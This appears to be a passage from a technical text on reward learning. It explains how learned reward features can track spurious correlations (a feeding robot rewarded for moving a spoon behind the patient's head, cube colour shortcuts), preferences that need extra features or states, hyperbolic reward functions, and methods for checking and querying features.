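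Optimal behaviour can therefore be a poor demonstration. In an example by Haug and colleagues, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can detect only the middle cell. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells. But a learner that goes left and alternates between the first two has the same visible feature counts and does very badly. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, a learner that matches the counts by alternating between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour does much less badly.

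The paper also proposes adding features one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the teaching risk most. On 20 by 20 grids with 100 true features, this consistently worked better than adding random features. It was slightly worse than simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which took far longer. Learners often did well even at a high teaching risk, so the bound is conservative. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, so only a teacher who knows them can use this method.

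### Learned features that track the wrong thing

A network that learns its own features may represent something that only correlated with good behaviour in the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

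| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher returns than the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In most training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them, so the robot earned more by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

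Missing inputs had an even larger effect. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's inputs, the robot's success rate at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so only the reward network needed that information.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately created a false correlation. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. An ordinary reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, so the model was mostly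 following colour.

If size and colour are separate features in Φ, a Bayesian posterior can represent uncertainty about how much each affects the reward, as with grass and wetness on the second lawn. But if a network has already combined them into a single frozen feature, the posterior can only represent uncertainty about that feature's weight, which can't distinguish the effect of size from that of colour.

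Hwang and colleagues therefore add a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits a run's feature vector into a part parallel to the reason's text embedding and a part perpendicular to it, then trains the parallel part to explain the preference and the perpendicular part not to. In models trained on two tasks with opposite colours, this raised accuracy after the colour swap to 82% with state inputs and 71% with images. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy with state inputs was still 78%. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well people's own explanations would work.

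Language models can learn similar shortcuts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to find the odd one out among five foods. In training, four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit. When that category changed, the model often did no better than random guessing, probably because it had learned to choose "not fruit". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and style as features that can affect a learned reward without affecting the true one. Training a language model on such a reward can make its answers longer without making them better.

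### Preferences that need more features or more states

Some preferences are not weighted sums of the current features, even if those features record everything relevant. How to fix this depends on whether the current state and action still determine the reward.

Adding a feature is enough to represent a threshold within one step. Suppose crossing up to one metre of grass is harmless but crossing more leaves tracks. The short route always crosses one metre, and the gate route crosses either none or two, with the same expected amount of grass as the short route. A feature that equals 1 for crossings of more than one metre distinguishes the routes, because its expected count is 0 on the short route and 0.45 on the gate route. The designer has to know the threshold or fit weights for several possible thresholds.

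If the reward depends on whether a total has passed a threshold, the state has to hold more information. In the rain, the robot may need several attempts to leave G1. If the first step there does no harm but each later one does, the state has to record whether the robot has just arrived, which adds only one state in this example. A counter from 0 to 3 can multiply the number of states by four and the work of solving directly for a policy's value by about 64.

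A linear reward can represent an interaction only if it has a feature for that combination, like the one for wet grass. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, and including them all requires much more data. A neural network can fail to learn a combination even when it has the necessary inputs. In the scratching task of Tien and colleagues, a scratch counts only if the robot touches the target far enough from its previous point of contact and without pressing too hard. The reward network received all this information, including the previous step, but still failed even with more data, a larger network and error-free preferences. Adding a feature for a successful scratch improved performance drastically, but writing that feature required knowing the rule.

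Other preferences depend on history. An owner may want the robot to alternate between routes so that the grass can recover. An ordinary reward can express this preference if the state includes the previous route, but each independent yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states. Evaluating a given policy doesn't require this growth, because one can calculate the features from complete recorded runs and average them. The expected return is still a dot product, but finding the best policy generally requires the larger state.

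Attitudes to risk concern the return of a whole run. With a grass weight of −1, the short route always returns 0.52, while the gate route returns 1.42 or −0.38. Suppose the owner counts negative returns twice. The short route is still worth 0.52, but the gate route is worth only (1.42 − 0.76)/2 = 0.33. One can represent this attitude by including the accumulated return and the current discount in the state and giving the adjusted value as a reward at the end. But the accumulated return depends on w, so each new set of weights requires a new calculation. Storing accumulated features instead avoids this but can require a very large number of states.

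Even with a larger state, some attitudes to risk cannot be written as an expected reward. Suppose the owner scores a policy by its mean return minus the variance. The short and long routes have no variance, so they score 0.52 and 0.916. A coin flip between them has a mean of 0.718 and a variance of 0.039, so it scores 0.679, which is less than the average of the two routes' scores. An expected reward would give the coin flip that average. Adding features does not fix this, so the owner needs a different objective.

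### Distance instead of a dot product

One can also replace the weighted sum inside the reward. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the highest reward to states whose features are close to a learned ideal point θ:

r(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²

With ordinary Euclidean distance, this equals θ · φ − ½(‖φ‖² + ‖θ‖²), which is still linear if one adds ‖φ‖² and a constant as features. The new method measures distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space where volume grows exponentially with radius. For a curvature of −1, the distance is

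d = arcosh( √(1 + ‖φ‖²) √(1 + ‖θ‖²) − φ · θ )

This formula creates interactions without a separate parameter for each pair of features. For example, when θ = (1, 1), changing the second feature from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 0.24 if the first is 0 and by 0.42 if the first is 1. With Euclidean distance, the increase is 0.5 in both cases.

Rusu and colleagues tested hyperbolic rewards on 32 by 32 grids where being near objects of two particular colours gave a positive reward, but being near only the first colour gave a negative one. The hyperbolic rewards led to smaller policy losses than a linear reward or a neural network, especially with many objects on the grid. The researchers also modelled visitors' movements in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, using the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates as features. The best hyperbolic model predicted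 movements more accurately than the alternatives and had only 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for the neural network. The test set contained only four visits, so the museum result is weak evidence of a general advantage.

With the hyperbolic form, feature counts no longer determine a policy's return. For θ = (1, 1), a policy that spends half its time at features (0, 0) and half at (1, 1) has an average reward of −0.33. Another that divides its time equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average features but an average reward of −0.42. One can still calculate uᵀr for each sampled θ, but this requires recomputing the reward for every state the policy visits instead of taking a dot product of k numbers. The average return over the sampled θ also no longer equals the return under the average θ. Maximum entropy fitting has a convex objective for linear rewards, but convexity is not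 guaranteed for the hyperbolic form, so the fit may depend on its starting point.

### Checking the features

The easiest check is to test the features on held-out preferences. This can reveal features that fail to predict choices between runs like those in the training data, but Tien and colleagues' results show that it reveals little about other runs. In one test, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%. A more informative test includes runs from the optimised policy, as the rankings of do-nothing policies in Atari games did. It should also include pairs that separate suspected causes, such as a large blue cube and a small red one.

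A more direct test is to find situations that have the same feature values but that the expert treats differently. If two routes have the same feature counts, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the owner will choose each half the time. If the owner chooses the same route in at least nine of ten independent comparisons, the features are probably missing something, since an even split would produce such a result only about 2% of the time. This test could detect the flower bed without any estimate of the weights, though it cannot identify the missing feature. Different actions in two cells with the same features are not enough to show that a feature is missing, because the cells may lead to different places, so one has to compare their successor features.

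A richer feature set can reveal uncertainty that a smaller one hides. Suppose the designer gives P2 its own feature, and the owner again takes the short route. The owner may tolerate grass or dislike P2, and the larger model allows both explanations. Value at risk can then account for the second possibility. If a policy's ranking changes when the features do, the designer knows which comparison to ask about. This check finds only omissions that the richer set covers, and the richer set may not be the best one for training. In the reaching task, performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that Tien and colleagues left in.

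Asking the expert directly can help when demonstrations don't show whether they care about a feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely between demonstrations and compare this variation with simulations of an expert who does or doesn't pay attention to the feature. A large variation could mean that the expert is indifferent to the feature or was concentrating on something else, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. Watching the robot's current behaviour first did not help.

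*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) later replaced the extra demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. The method keeps the posterior for well-demonstrated features, discards it for poorly demonstrated ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then chooses the questions that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In simulations, this improved the normalised reward by 13% over standard active learning after five questions. Telling people which feature to consider improved the results further in a study with another 12 participants. But in simulations with only one poorly demonstrated feature, performance eventually declined, because answers about that feature alone do not show how to balance it against the others.

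Both methods start from a list of candidate features, and in both user studies the researchers told the robot which feature needed attention. The methods could reveal that the owner's view of grass is unclear, but not that P2 is a flower bed if flowers are not on the list. Finding that out requires an open question, such as asking the owner why they avoid a route that the robot rates highly.
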